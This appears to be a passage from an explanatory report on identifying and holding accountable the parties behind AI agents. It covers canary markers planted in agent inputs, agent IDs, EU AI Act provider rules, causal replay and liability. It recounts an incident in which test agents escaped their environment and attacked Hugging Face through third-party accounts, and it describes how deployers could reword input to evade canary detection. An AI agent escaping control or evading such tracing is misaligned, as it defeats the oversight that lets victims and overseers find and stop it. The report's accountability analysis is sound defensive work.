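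Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists further corrections from the following day. Hugging Face clarified that the maintainers of ExploitGym, the test OpenAI was running, had no part in how OpenAI ran it. The program on Modal had the name of another test, CyberGym, but an unknown third party had put it there and added an entry point that the original doesn't have.

The account that a victim can see may be several steps away from the one behind the agent. The agents used four accounts on four outside services during the attack, according to OpenAI (2026). Modal's customer and the owner of the Organization 1 account were both victims. If Hugging Face had blamed whoever owned the machine that attacked it, it would have blamed the wrong party, as German authorities did with Spanish cucumbers.

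### Planting something to search for

The stolen credentials accidentally worked as a marker because they were distinctive strings that passed from Hugging Face into files OpenAI later searched. *Who Owns This Agent?* proposes planting such markers deliberately. Someone gives the agent distinctive content to read, known as a canary, and the host then searches its logs for that content.

The protocol involves five parties: the victim, the agent, the deployer who runs the agent, the host that runs the model, and an authority. The authority could be the police, a platform's abuse team or another body that hosts have agreed to deal with. For the clinic's unwanted bookings, it would work like this:

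1. The clinic reports the agent to the abuse team of its booking platform, which acts as the authority.
2. The team answers the agent's next request with a message that contains an unusual reference, such as QX-58213-HERON, and notes that the agent read it at 14:03.
3. The team sends the reference to every participating host and asks each to search from 14:02 to 14:05.
4. Each host searches the inputs that it logged in those three minutes. The one that runs the agent's model finds the reference in a session and looks up the account.
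5. That host can warn the deployer, restrict or suspend the account, or give the account holder's details to the authorities if the law allows it.

Because the window is narrow, a host has to search only the sessions active in those minutes instead of months of logs. The authority doesn't see anyone else's conversations.

When an agent doesn't accept incoming messages, the authority has to leave the canary where it expects the agent to go next, such as the next clinic on an alphabetical list. If it guesses wrong, the search finds nothing, but nobody else falls under suspicion. An agent that only sends messages and never reads anything can't pick up a canary.

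Hugging Face might not have needed to plant anything, because the search also works with a long string that the agent has already read, as long as it is unique within the time window. The agents had been reading Hugging Face's files for more than two days. If the main hosts had agreed to run such searches, one of these strings might have led to OpenAI within hours. But OpenAI would have had to search its own research systems for evidence against itself. The protocol works only if the host is honest and still has the logs, which it wouldn't under a no-retention contract.

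### Exact codes and combinations of properties

An unusual reference is the simplest kind of canary. In the paper's experiments, the search found every code that reached the model. Some codes didn't reach it because many agents clean up a web page before the model reads it and may remove hidden text. Codes in visible text got through much more often. Even when another AI model first extracted the useful parts of the page, codes in the eight best placements reached the model more than 60% of the time.

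A deployer who expects canaries can reword all incoming text, which destroys an exact code. The researchers therefore tested canaries made of properties that survive rewording, such as a caller's mood, a topic or the layout of a page. The authority secretly picks five at random from a list of about 30 such properties and works them into what the agent will read. The host uses a classifier to count how many of the five appear in each session, and flags sessions with enough of them.

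The researchers tried this in three settings.

| What the agent does | Properties needed | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions flagged | Unmarked sessions tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats with people | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 180,000 |
| Reads web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | About 200,000 |
| Solves hacking puzzles | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 150 |

The detection rates are promising, but they come from laboratory data, and nobody has yet tried the method on a host's real logs. An AI model wrote the conversations, and the false-match rate for the puzzles comes from about five sessions out of 150. The marked web pages and puzzle sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

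The false matches would be a serious problem at scale. If 10,000 conversations were active during the window, a rate of 1.5% would wrongly flag 150. With nine properties and a threshold of six, the rate fell to 0.2%, or 20 conversations, but the search then found only 79% of the marked ones. The paper treats the matches as candidates for the host's staff to review, which seems right, because a host that suspended every flagged account would mostly be suspending uninvolved users.

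A second canary would shorten the list. The authority would pick a new secret set, mark another message to the same agent, and keep only the sessions that match both times. If errors in the two rounds are unrelated, 10,000 sessions would produce 0.04 false matches on average, and the right session would be found 62% of the time (0.79²).

### Chance matches among a million sessions

Combining properties can narrow a search because signals that are common on their own can be rare together. If four independent signals each appear by chance in 1% of sessions, the chance that a given session has all four is 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million. A search of a million sessions would then average 0.01 false matches, so about one such search in 100 would flag an innocent session.

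| Signals that must all appear | Expected false matches in a million sessions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.01 |

If ten hosts each search a million sessions, the last figure rises to 0.1. Every match they find is false if none of them runs the agent's model.

The calculation depends heavily on the signals being independent. If the four signals are an angry tone, a demand for a refund, a request for a manager and a threat to sue, they will often occur together, because angry customers tend to do all of these. If 1% of customers are angry, and 30% of angry customers do each of the other three things independently, then 0.01 × 0.3³ of sessions have all four signals. That is 270 sessions in a million, compared with 0.01 in a million if all four signals were independent.

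The hacking experiment shows how large this effect can be. An average unmarked session had 6.3 of the classifier's 28 properties, so each property appeared in about 22.5% of sessions on average. If the properties had appeared independently, about one session in 34,000 would have contained all seven properties in a randomly chosen set. The measured rate was 1.8%, or one in 56. These sessions were unusually alike because they all came from the same 15 puzzles, but a host may well have thousands of similar customer service agents running at once. The paper acknowledges that the false match rate cannot be calculated from how common each property is, and that the host has to measure how often the properties appear together.

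### Deployers who try to avoid detection

Simple rewording had little effect on detection in web pages or puzzles, but reduced it from 96.4% to 83.1% in conversations. A deployer who knew the full list of properties, but not which five the authority had picked, could reduce detection further by altering each one it found. Detection then fell to 19.2% for conversations, but was still 93.9% for web pages and 71.4% for puzzles. A web page shows the same property in many places, whereas a short message may show it only once.

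According to the paper, evasion makes the agent worse at its job. In a separate test with nine properties, the host still found 84.7% of conversations after this kind of rewriting, and the rewritten messages had lost more than a quarter of their names and numbers. A deployer could also ignore any content that might contain a canary, but in the experiments that meant discarding 84% of ordinary conversations or 46% of ordinary web pages. These losses are a fairly strong deterrent for a scammer who has to remember what each victim said, but a weaker one for someone whose agent hardly needs to understand the replies.

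A deployer can escape the search by running an open-weight model on a private machine. *Who Owns This Agent?* argues that even serious attackers use hosted models because these models are better and easier to set up. In one case, a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude Code against about 30 targets. In another, a single attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. These cases show that some capable attackers use hosted models, but not what share do, because a model running on a private machine is less likely to be identified after an attack.

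### Identifiers that agents carry in advance

Another approach is to give agents identifiers, much like number plates. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes one for each "instance", which is roughly one user's session with a system. An ordinary user account isn't enough because one user may run many agents, and an agent's key for one website doesn't identify it to other websites.

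In their basic design, the identifier has two parts. One names the system and changes when the underlying model changes, and the other is unique to the instance. The ID also contains or links to other information:

| Information | What the clinic's investigator could do with it |
|---|---|
| Which host runs the agent | Ask the right company immediately |
| Instance number | Let the host find the session without searching |
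| System and documentation | Check whether other agents have the same fault |
| Past incidents | See whether the agent has done this before |
| IDs of agents that created it, or that it created | Follow a chain of agents back to the first one |
| The user's identity | Contact the person directly |

Chan and colleagues would include the user's identity only where the stakes are high, for example when an agent controls critical infrastructure. The clinic wouldn't need it, because the host and the instance number are enough to begin an investigation. The host can withhold the user's name until someone has a legal right to it.

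The links between agents matter when one agent creates others. Chan and colleagues imagine a scammer whose agent starts several more at different hosts to make phone calls. The phone company stores each calling agent's ID, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues admit that the police could probably do the same by tracing network addresses, so in this case IDs would mainly save time.

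An ID is useful only if it is hard to fake. An attacker could alter a genuine ID on its way to the clinic, which an encrypted connection prevents, or invent one and attribute it to a real host, which a digital signature exposes. An attacker could also copy a genuine ID onto another agent, which could send investigators after an innocent user. To stop copying, the host has to tie the ID to the particular request or message that the agent sends. Chan and colleagues say that an ID should probably never be the only evidence.

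### What the standards cover so far

Companies and standards bodies have built parts of what is needed to trace an agent's action to the account behind it. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) surveyed the field and found that the most mature part is authentication, which establishes which program is connecting. A service can check a running program's properties and then issue it a short-lived certificate. The certificate identifies the program, but not the model inside it or the instructions it is following.

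Google's A2A protocol, which lets agents communicate with each other, uses an "Agent Card" that lists an agent's name, address and skills. The agent's owner writes the card and nobody else has to check it, so a dishonest owner can put anything on it.

The biggest gap is in delegation, where a person authorises an agent to act for them. A digital token can already identify the user and the agent separately, so a website can check that an assistant is acting for a particular patient. Problems start when the assistant passes the job to a second agent, which passes it to a third. Each step should allow less than the one before, so that an agent allowed to book one appointment can't give another agent permission to cancel them all. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every website along the way trace such a chain back to a person. A draft at the Internet Engineering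 Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is meant to cover more of the problem, but its security section was still an unwritten placeholder ("TODO Security") when they reviewed it.

Many organisations don't use the existing tools. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations gave agents their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared keys. If six agents share a key, you can't tell from the log which one made the booking.

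Researchers have proposed broader identities for agents. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil and Al Kafi, 2026) proposes combining a fingerprint of the model, a record of the agent's behavior, a cryptographic key and a signed link to the human responsible for the agent. *MAGIQ* (2026) describes a scheme that registers each agent to a particular user and device. Under either proposal, users could not avoid responsibility by saying they had shared a key, but someone would still have to verify each user's identity at registration.

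### Registering agents

A public register would let strangers look up an agent. *How to Count AIs* (2026) compares the register to the company registers that banks consult before lending. The agent would sign its request with a private key, and the other party's software would check the signature against the register, probably in 100 to 300 milliseconds. That is fast enough for a purchase, but the register would have to be online whenever agents do business.

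*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a similar proposal by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach for tiered registration, in which the most basic tier gives an agent a unique identifier. The paper adds that the EU's database of high-risk systems doesn't connect an entry to what the system does when it runs, and probably leaves out most agents.

Singapore's cybersecurity agency has taken a smaller step. According to Otsuka and colleagues, its October 2025 guidance tells organisations to keep a registry of the agents they trust and to check those agents' credentials. This helps an organisation recognise its own agents, but it doesn't help the clinic identify an agent that belongs to someone else.

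### Who would require IDs, and who would go without

Chan and colleagues expect pressure to adopt agent IDs to come from the services that agents use. A bank could demand an ID before an agent moves a large sum, and a phone company could demand one before an agent makes a call. Governments could require the riskiest services to demand IDs, and large companies could refuse to deal with agents that have none. Websites adopted encrypted connections in a similar way, after browsers began warning people about sites without them.

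They recommend limited trials, mostly where agents spend money or contact people, and they think services should still admit agents without an ID. A service could limit how many requests those agents make. That might be enough for the clinic, since an agent that can make only two bookings a day can't fill the calendar.

People who run agents on their own computers have no host to issue an ID. Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free certificates. That would keep hobbyists from losing access, but a Let's Encrypt certificate shows only that its holder controls a web address, not who the holder is. With a similar ID, the clinic could recognize a returning agent and still not know whom to contact about it.

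IDs would probably have been little help in identifying the agents that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI might have attached IDs to the agents' normal traffic, but the agents had escaped from the test environment and were working through other people's machines and accounts. A canary could still have reached them, because anything they read had to go back to the model.

| | ID in advance | Canary |
|---|---|---|
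| Who has to cooperate | Hosts or deployers, and the services that check IDs | The authority and the host |
| Harm that is already over | Works if the service kept the ID | Works only if the agent read something distinctive and the host still has the log |
| Agent that uses someone else's account | May lead to the wrong person | Leads to the session that read the canary |
| Open-weight model on a private machine | Only if the owner registers | Doesn't work |
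| Effect on other users | Their agents carry IDs all the time | The host searches their sessions if they are active in the window |

### Searches that look for people

A host that can identify an agent by what it has read can also identify the person using it. A government could put an unusual phrase on an opposition party's website and ask hosts whose AI assistants read it between noon and one o'clock. The search would correctly identify those users, even though they had done nothing wrong.

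*Who Owns This Agent?* proposes safeguards. Only authorised bodies could request a search, and hosts would verify each request, limit how many they accept and record them for audit. Hosts would run the search internally and review any match through their abuse team or a legal process before acting on it. The threshold for a match would be stricter where a mistake would do more harm.

These rules are sensible, but most of them rely on the host to refuse improper requests, which is difficult when a request comes from the government of a country where the host does business. The protocol also keeps each request secret from the deployer. That makes sense while an agent is still causing harm, but someone wrongly identified by a search might never find out. It would help if the authority had to show a record of the harmful behaviour first, and if the host had to tell the account holder about the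 search afterwards. Where possible, the authority should also put the canary in a message to the suspected agent instead of on a public page.

Searching for an exact code is much less intrusive than searching for a combination of properties. A search for QX-58213-HERON returns only sessions that contain that reference. To find an angry caller with a certain way of speaking, the host has to run a classifier over every conversation in the window, and it could use the same classifier to find people who sound angry about a politician. Hosts could reasonably agree to search for codes but require a court order for anything broader.

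IDs create a different privacy problem because they leave a trail even when nobody is investigating. Chan and colleagues compare them to cookies, which let advertisers track people across websites. Services could use an agent's history to infer its user's preferences or to refuse users they consider risky. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that attackers might use IDs to identify particular agents and their users, and leaves open when an ID should link to a user at all.

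As with marks on pictures, a new random ID each time would make people harder to follow. But a clinic that blocked the booking agent on Monday wouldn't recognise it on Tuesday. The clinic would have to report each new ID to the host and rely on the host to notice that they all belong to one account.

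## Who answers when several parties shaped the output

Suppose every record in the clinic's case survived. Investigators have the conversation, the patient's login, the hash of the model file and the names of everyone involved, including the student abroad behind the username. The patient's lawyer writes to all of them. The clinic replies that it bought a finished product. The software firm blames the model. The student points to a warning on the download page that the model was for research only. The AI lab shows that its original model gives the right dose, and the cloud company says it only rents out machines.

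All these replies could be true. Everyone on the list, even the cloud company, contributed to the answer, but that doesn't mean every contribution caused the mistake. Knowing who caused the mistake also doesn't settle who had a duty to prevent it. The clinic may have had a duty to test the chatbot on common drugs before offering it to patients, even if its settings had no effect on the dose.

### When somebody else becomes the provider

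The EU's AI Act places most of the duties for a high-risk system on its provider, but another party can become the provider. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, this happens when that party puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a "substantial modification" to one, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system. It must still help the new provider by supplying documentation, disclosing known faults and giving access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

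Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that a modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the conformity assessment (the check that a high-risk system meets the rules) and it either affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. Suppose the clinic's chatbot counts as a high-risk medical device in every row below except the second.

| What the clinic does | Does the clinic become the provider? |
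|---|---|
| Changes the instructions so that replies are shorter | Probably not, if the firm planned for such changes |
| Tells a chatbot sold for booking appointments to advise on doses | Yes, if the new purpose makes it high-risk |
| Trains the chatbot further on its own patient letters | Probably, if this affects accuracy and the firm hadn't planned for it |
| Sells the chatbot to other clinics under its own name | Yes, even if it changes nothing else |

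Changed instructions are the hardest to judge. Schnurr describes a personnel department that adjusts how a recruitment system scores candidates, using controls that the vendor supplied. The code and training data stay the same, but the risk may change. If the vendor's original assessment covers a wide range of settings, the vendor remains the provider when the customer changes them. A narrow assessment makes it more likely that the customer becomes the provider. The vendor therefore has some influence over who answers for the customer's settings.

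A provider can't rely on its terms of service alone to exclude high-risk uses if its marketing or examples promote them, according to draft Commission guidelines described by datalawgy in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

Further training by the student raises a different problem, because Article 25 covers changes to systems and the student changed a model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, says the Act doesn't address who is responsible for compliance after someone modifies a general-purpose model. It describes a test under which the modifier becomes the provider of a new model after using a third as much computing power as the original training. For a given model, computing power is roughly proportional to the amount of training text, so if the lab used 15 trillion tokens, the student would need about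 five trillion tokens of medical text to reach the threshold. But one billion tokens could easily be enough to introduce a dangerous mistake.

When a product is resold, a contract can leave the provider's duties with the software firm. Without such a contract, the clinic becomes responsible for a product it may not understand, so the firm's duty to cooperate matters.

None of this applies to the clinic yet, because the 2026 amendment postponed Article 25 along with the other high-risk rules. Ordinary liability law, not the provider's role, determines who must compensate the patient.

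### Harm without a new provider

Article 25 works best when one party makes one obvious change. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital where one company's AI system scores patients' risk before surgery, and another company's system uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. An update improves the first system's scores for elderly patients. Its provider had planned for the update, so it probably isn't a substantial modification. But the ward system's makers never tested it with the new scores, and it may now miss patients who are getting worse, even though nobody has changed it. If it does, the update would have contributed to the harm without making anyone a new provider.

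An agent can also start doing high-risk work that no one deliberately gave it. Schnurr thinks the rule on changes of purpose fits such systems poorly, because it assumes that a person chose the new purpose.

Since 2 August 2026, a person refused a loan on the basis of a high-risk system's output has had the right to demand that the deployer explain what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Mahale points out that the provider, who probably knows most about how the system works, has no duty to this person under the article that grants this right. The clinic's patient couldn't use the right, because it covers only the high-risk uses listed in the Act.

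### Running the case again with one part changed

Investigators can test what caused an answer by rerunning the recorded case with one component replaced. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) does this for failed agent runs. It replaces one step with a corrected version and reruns the later steps. If any correction turns the failure into a success, the step counts as a cause.

A rerun can also succeed by luck. *ReplayRCA* (2026) cites a dataset in which unguided reruns repaired 6.9% of failures. If each attempt had that chance, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about half the time (1 − 0.931¹⁰), even if the correction did nothing.

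Mahale compares three ways to measure a step's effect. All of them change the step and compare the average result with what originally happened. One reruns the later steps with new random numbers, another reruns them with the original random numbers, and the third keeps them exactly as they were.

Mahale tried these measures on an artificial chain of four steps where the real causes were known. Each of the first three steps outputs 0 or 1 at random. The fourth copies the second step's output nine times out of ten and otherwise outputs the opposite. The final score is the average of the second and fourth outputs, so the first and third steps have no effect. In the recorded run, the second and fourth steps both output 1, so the score was 1.

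| Step changed | Real role | Effect with new random numbers | Effect with the original random numbers | Effect with later steps fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Looks up information | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 3 | None | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Acts on the information | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With new random numbers, step 1 looks exactly as important as step 2. Rerunning the chain from step 1 also gives step 2 a new random choice, and that choice lowers the average score. More reruns wouldn't help, because Mahale proves the two effects are identical on every run of this chain. Reusing the original random numbers gives step 1 its correct effect of zero. Holding the later steps fixed shows that half of step 2's effect was direct and the other half came from its influence on step 4.

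But a measured effect of zero doesn't prove that a step was harmless. In about one run in ten, step 4 does the opposite of step 2, and the score is 0.5. If an investigator changes step 2 in one of these runs and reuses the random numbers, step 4 changes too and the score stays at 0.5. Step 2 appears to have no effect, although its direct effect is 0.25. A company that got this result for its own component could wrongly present it as proof of innocence.

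The result also depends on the question asked. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) identifies the last step that could still change the outcome, while Mahale's measure identifies the step whose own choice made the most difference. The two methods gave different steps in 52 of 60 simulated runs. Mahale considers both answers defensible, so the parties to a dispute should agree on the question before anyone sees the results.

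The mathematics is convincing, but the evidence comes from small artificial examples. Mahale designed a test of whether ordinary logs identify the true causes in a real system, but had no live system to run it on.

### Separating the model from the instructions

The clinic's investigators would have to replace the instructions and weights deliberately, because both are fixed and there is no random choice to repeat. Suppose they ask the patient's question 1,000 times with each combination and get these invented results:

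| Model | Instructions | Replies recommending a daily dose |
|---|---|---|
| Lab's original | Plain | 0 |
| Lab's original | Firm's | 0 |
| Student's derivative | Plain | 40 |
| Student's derivative | Firm's | 300 |

Replacing the derivative prevents 300 wrong replies, and replacing the firm's instructions prevents 260. These add up to 560, more than the 300 wrong replies there were, because most of them needed both causes. Shah's method can divide the total using Shapley values, which average a component's effect over every order in which the components could be added. The derivative adds 40 wrong replies if it comes first and 300 if it comes second, so its share is 170. The instructions add 0 if they come first and 260 if they come second, so their share is 130.

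These figures shouldn't directly set each party's share of the compensation. A court could reasonably make the firm pay far more than 130/300 of the damages, because the firm sold the model to clinics, while the student gave it away with a warning.

This kind of test also needs unusually good records. Mahale says most monitoring software can already reconstruct the order of steps, but a replay also requires the random numbers and hardware details. Investigators need to know which tools are safe to run again, since repeating a step that orders medicine could order it twice. They should also judge the outcome by a fixed rule instead of asking another AI model, because variation in that model's answers would make the result harder to interpret.

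The most expensive record to keep is the probabilities the model gave to possible next words. Investigators need it to keep two runs comparable after a change. If the change moves 18% of the probability to other words, the best method still picks the same word 82% of the time. A simpler method that doesn't need the record picked the same word as rarely as 0.4% of the time in simulations with 100,000 possible words. The AI Act doesn't require companies to keep enough information to replay a run this way.

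### Sharing liability when the source is unknown

Sometimes a court has to decide without knowing whose product caused the harm. For decades, US doctors prescribed DES, a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriages. Some daughters born from those pregnancies later developed cancer. Judith Sindell sued several manufacturers but couldn't identify the one that had made her mother's pills, because about 200 companies had sold the drug.

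In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court ruled by four votes to three that Sindell could proceed if the companies she sued had made a substantial share of the drug DES that her mother might have taken. Each company would be liable in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it hadn't made the pills in question. One company had already left the case by showing that it began making DES only after Sindell was born.

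Dividing damages by market share can be unfair in a single case, since a company may pay for harm caused by another's pills. It is fairer over many cases, because the companies used the same formula and their pills were equally dangerous, so a company that sold 20% of the pills probably caused about 20% of the harm.

AI models don't work like that. Suppose the patient used one of three chatbots and no records survive to show which one. Assume that they receive 100,000 questions like the patient's between them:

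| Chatbot | Questions answered | Wrong answers per 10,000 | Total wrong answers | Liability by market share | Actual share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60,000 | 1 | 6 | 60% | 4% |
| B | 30,000 | 10 | 30 | 30% | 22% |
| C | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 10% | 74% |

Dividing liability by market share would make the safest company pay the most. California courts faced a similar problem with asbestos. In 1988, an appeal court refused to divide liability this way for asbestos products in general because some are more dangerous than others, but in 1992 another allowed it for brake pads with similar asbestos content.

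A court could instead divide liability by expected wrong answers. That would require saved copies of the versions in use at the time. It would also require a separate test for each kind of question, because a chatbot that is unreliable on methotrexate may be good on insulin. Sindell's rule fits better when many hosts serve the same open-weight model with the same settings and the patient doesn't know which one answered. Even then, the court would need to know how many questions each host handled. Download counts wouldn't help, since one person may download a model and never use it while another uses it to serve a million patients.

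### A known source and a disputed duty

Responsibility can also be disputed when the source is known. OpenAI publicly accepted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and on 16 November 2026 California sued it over the attack. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, and ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents had escaped.

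The dispute is therefore mainly about duty. Bonta argues that OpenAI's safety promises misled the public, which would break California's law on unfair business practices. He also argues that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with rights the whole community shares. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI also pointed to the safeguards and reports it has produced since July. This reply doesn't answer the main accusation, because a problem common to the industry may still be foreseeable, but it could help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the time.

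The two sides also disagree about disclosure. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Bonta says the company refused to give details of the rest, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

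California is asking the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, and to penalize each of two OpenAI entities up to $2,500 per proven violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total at most $400,000. They could be far higher if it counted every misled customer. Either way, orders that change how OpenAI tests its models may matter more than the penalties.

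The case is at an early stage, and Bonta's accusations remain unproven. *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026) reports that he was still setting them out in his newsletter on 22 November. The state is suing on behalf of the public, so Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim to recover its losses.

### Should the original lab answer for derivatives?

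The clinic's patient has a practical reason to pursue the AI lab, which is easy to find and has money to pay. Better reasons are that the lab chose to release weights it could never recall, and that it could have tested beforehand how easily further training made them unsafe. Also, if the original model already gave wrong doses, every derivative might inherit the fault, and one lab can fix it before release far more easily than thousands of clinics can find it afterwards.

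The case against holding the lab responsible is that it can't inspect every derivative of its model or control what others do with them. If it had to pay for all the resulting mistakes, it might stop releasing weights. Hospitals would then lose models they can run privately, and researchers would lose models they can examine. The student could also introduce an error that no reasonable test of the original would have found.

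Rerunning the patient's question on the original model would help separate these situations. If the original makes the same mistake, the lab should have to explain it. If only the derivative makes it, as in the invented results above, the student's training is the more likely cause. That wouldn't fully clear the lab if the student only removed a safeguard that the lab knew was easy to remove. The lab's duty would then depend on what it knew before release and whether it could have made the safeguard harder to remove.

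The AI Act requires suppliers such as the lab to agree in writing with the provider of a high-risk system on the information and technical access the provider needs. People who publish free open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. It is hard to see how this requirement would work in the clinic's case, because the software firm took the file from a stranger's page and the lab may never have heard of the firm.

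The software firm seems the best party to answer to the patient first. It chose an anonymous model despite the warning, wrote the instructions and charged clinics for the result. It could also have tested the chatbot on common drugs before selling it. Holding the lab responsible for faults already in its weights would still give it a reason to test them, without making it liable for every fault in models derived from them. The student is harder to deal with, because a court might find that the extra training caused the error, yet the patient might never collect any money.

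## Why parties would keep and disclose traces

The software firm that should answer to the clinic's patient also decides how long to keep its chat logs. Good logs help a firm find its own mistakes, but people who sue the firm may also use them as evidence.

### What logs do to a firm's liability

Suppose the firm has a 1% chance each year of being involved in one serious injury, with damages of $10 million. Courts hold the firm liable 10% of the time without logs, because few victims can prove their case, and 50% of the time with them. Multiplying the chance of injury, the damages and the chance of liability gives an expected cost of $10,000 a year without logs and $50,000 with them. Keeping logs therefore adds $40,000 a year, before the firm pays for storage or staff.

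Now suppose courts distrust firms without records and hold them liable 90% of the time. Going without logs costs $90,000 a year, so keeping them saves $40,000, again before other costs.

Careful firms benefit much more from this change than careless ones. Suppose courts hold a firm with logs liable in 90% of cases where its chatbot was at fault and 10% of cases where it wasn't. Suppose also that a careful firm's chatbot is at fault in one case in ten, and a careless firm's in nine in ten.

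| Expected liability per year | Careful firm | Careless firm |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps logs | $18,000 | $82,000 |
| No logs, patient has to prove everything | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| No logs, courts usually hold the firm liable | $90,000 | $90,000 |

Under the stricter rule, logs save the careful firm $72,000 a year and the careless one only $8,000. If logging costs $20,000 a year, the careless firm still won't keep logs unless it expects a further penalty of at least $12,000 a year, such as a $120,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of inspection each year.

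Once someone is in hospital, the harm is certain and the firm has far more money at stake. Logs that raise its chance of liability from 10% to 50% now add $4 million to its expected costs. A firm that was happy to keep logs before the injury may then want to get rid of them. Giving hashes of the logs to an outsider beforehand makes this harder.

### Why food companies trace voluntarily

Many food companies traced their products before any law required it. *Traceability in the U.S. Food Supply* (Golan, Krissoff and colleagues, 2004) reported on interviews with produce, grain and beef companies. It found that companies traced products mostly to manage stock, limit recalls, and support claims that buyers can't check for themselves, such as "dolphin-safe" on a can of tuna.

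Traces would save money on AI recalls, as they do on other recalls. Suppose the software firm serves 400 clinics and has to refund each one $500 when it takes the chatbot offline. If it can tell from its logs that only 40 clinics used the faulty version, it can take the chatbot offline for those clinics alone and lose $20,000 instead of $200,000.

Records can also help a company prove that it was not at fault. Maple Leaf Foods, a Canadian meat company, began testing a DNA-based system for tracing pork it sold in Japan. According to *Liability and Traceability in Agri-Food Supply Chains* (Hobbs, 2006), one purpose was to let the company show that contaminated pork had come from someone else. The clinic's software firm could likewise use its logs to show that a screenshot was forged.

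Tracing also lets companies put pressure on their suppliers. *Information asymmetry and the role of traceability systems* (Hobbs, 2004) lists three functions of tracing: allocating liability, limiting the damage from contaminated food, and verifying quality before a sale.

*Traceability, Liability, and Incentives for Food Safety and Quality* (Pouliot and Sumner, 2008) models this effect in a supply chain of farms, marketers and consumers. Better tracing raises the liability costs of unsafe food, which gives farms and marketers a reason to supply safer food. When tracing is poor, they can free-ride on each other. For instance, if a buyer can't tell which of ten farms sent contaminated lettuce and splits the bill equally, the farm at fault pays a tenth of the damage and the other nine pay the rest. In the model, food safety gets worse as the number of farms and marketers grows.

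Companies also share a reputation. A later model in *Traceability, recalls, industry reputation and product safety* (Pouliot and Sumner, 2013) shows that tracing protects a whole industry by keeping recalls small. But the company that pays for the records gets only part of this benefit, so it will probably spend too little on them. Medical chatbot firms have the same problem if a scandal at one firm makes patients distrust every medical chatbot.

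### Which of these benefits researchers have measured

Empirical tests of these ideas are much rarer than theoretical models, and one of the best is discouraging. Toledo and Villas-Boas (2019), in *Safe or Not?*, studied egg sales in California after three recalls during a Salmonella outbreak in 2010. Companies could trace the contaminated eggs to individual boxes, and none were left in the shops. Sales still fell by 7% to 9%. Toledo concluded that producers of safe eggs "were meaningfully affected", according to AAEA's *Did the Salmonella Outbreaks Cause Decline in Egg Sales*. Sales might have fallen further without tracing, but it didn't fully protect innocent producers.

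There is some evidence that business customers will pay more for traceable goods. *Tracing Produce from Farm to Retail and Food Safety in the U.S* (Bahalou Horeh and Elbakidze, 2022) cites an estimate in its literature review that Canadian slaughterhouses would pay 2 to 6 Canadian cents more per pound of carcass for traceable steers, or C$16 to C$48 for an 800-pound carcass.

Bahalou Horeh and Elbakidze estimate the benefits of tracing lettuce at $48 million to $139 million a year. They acknowledge that this may be too high, because their model doesn't let farmers change their planting or harvesting after an outbreak.

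Companies' own accounts of their tracing are weaker evidence. Golan and colleagues concluded that US food producers had "developed an enormous capacity" to track food. But a few years later, government inspectors tried to trace 40 groceries and succeeded with only five. The study's interviewers had generally not checked companies' records, and some of the companies they visited were eligible to supply the government, so those companies may have been better than average at tracing. An AI company's statement that it can trace any answer deserves similar caution until an outsider has picked an answer and asked the company to trace it.

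### The EU's new liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will soon make it riskier to withhold records. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A patient doesn't have to show that a manufacturer was careless, but Mondaq's *Defective by design* explains that the patient must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it.

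The directive treats software developers, including developers of AI systems, as manufacturers (DataGuidance's *EU*). It covers injuries but not purely financial losses, so the methotrexate patient might have a claim, while a customer who took a bad mortgage on a bank chatbot's advice would not. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with JPMorgan's terms, which leave customers to bear the losses their AI agent causes.

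Even the patient's claim is uncertain, because the directive's preamble says that information is not a product. The software firm could argue that a wrong dose is only information. The patient could reply that the defect is in the software that produced the dose, and courts will have to decide.

The directive changes the value of logs through its rules on evidence. In the text of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the process works roughly like this:

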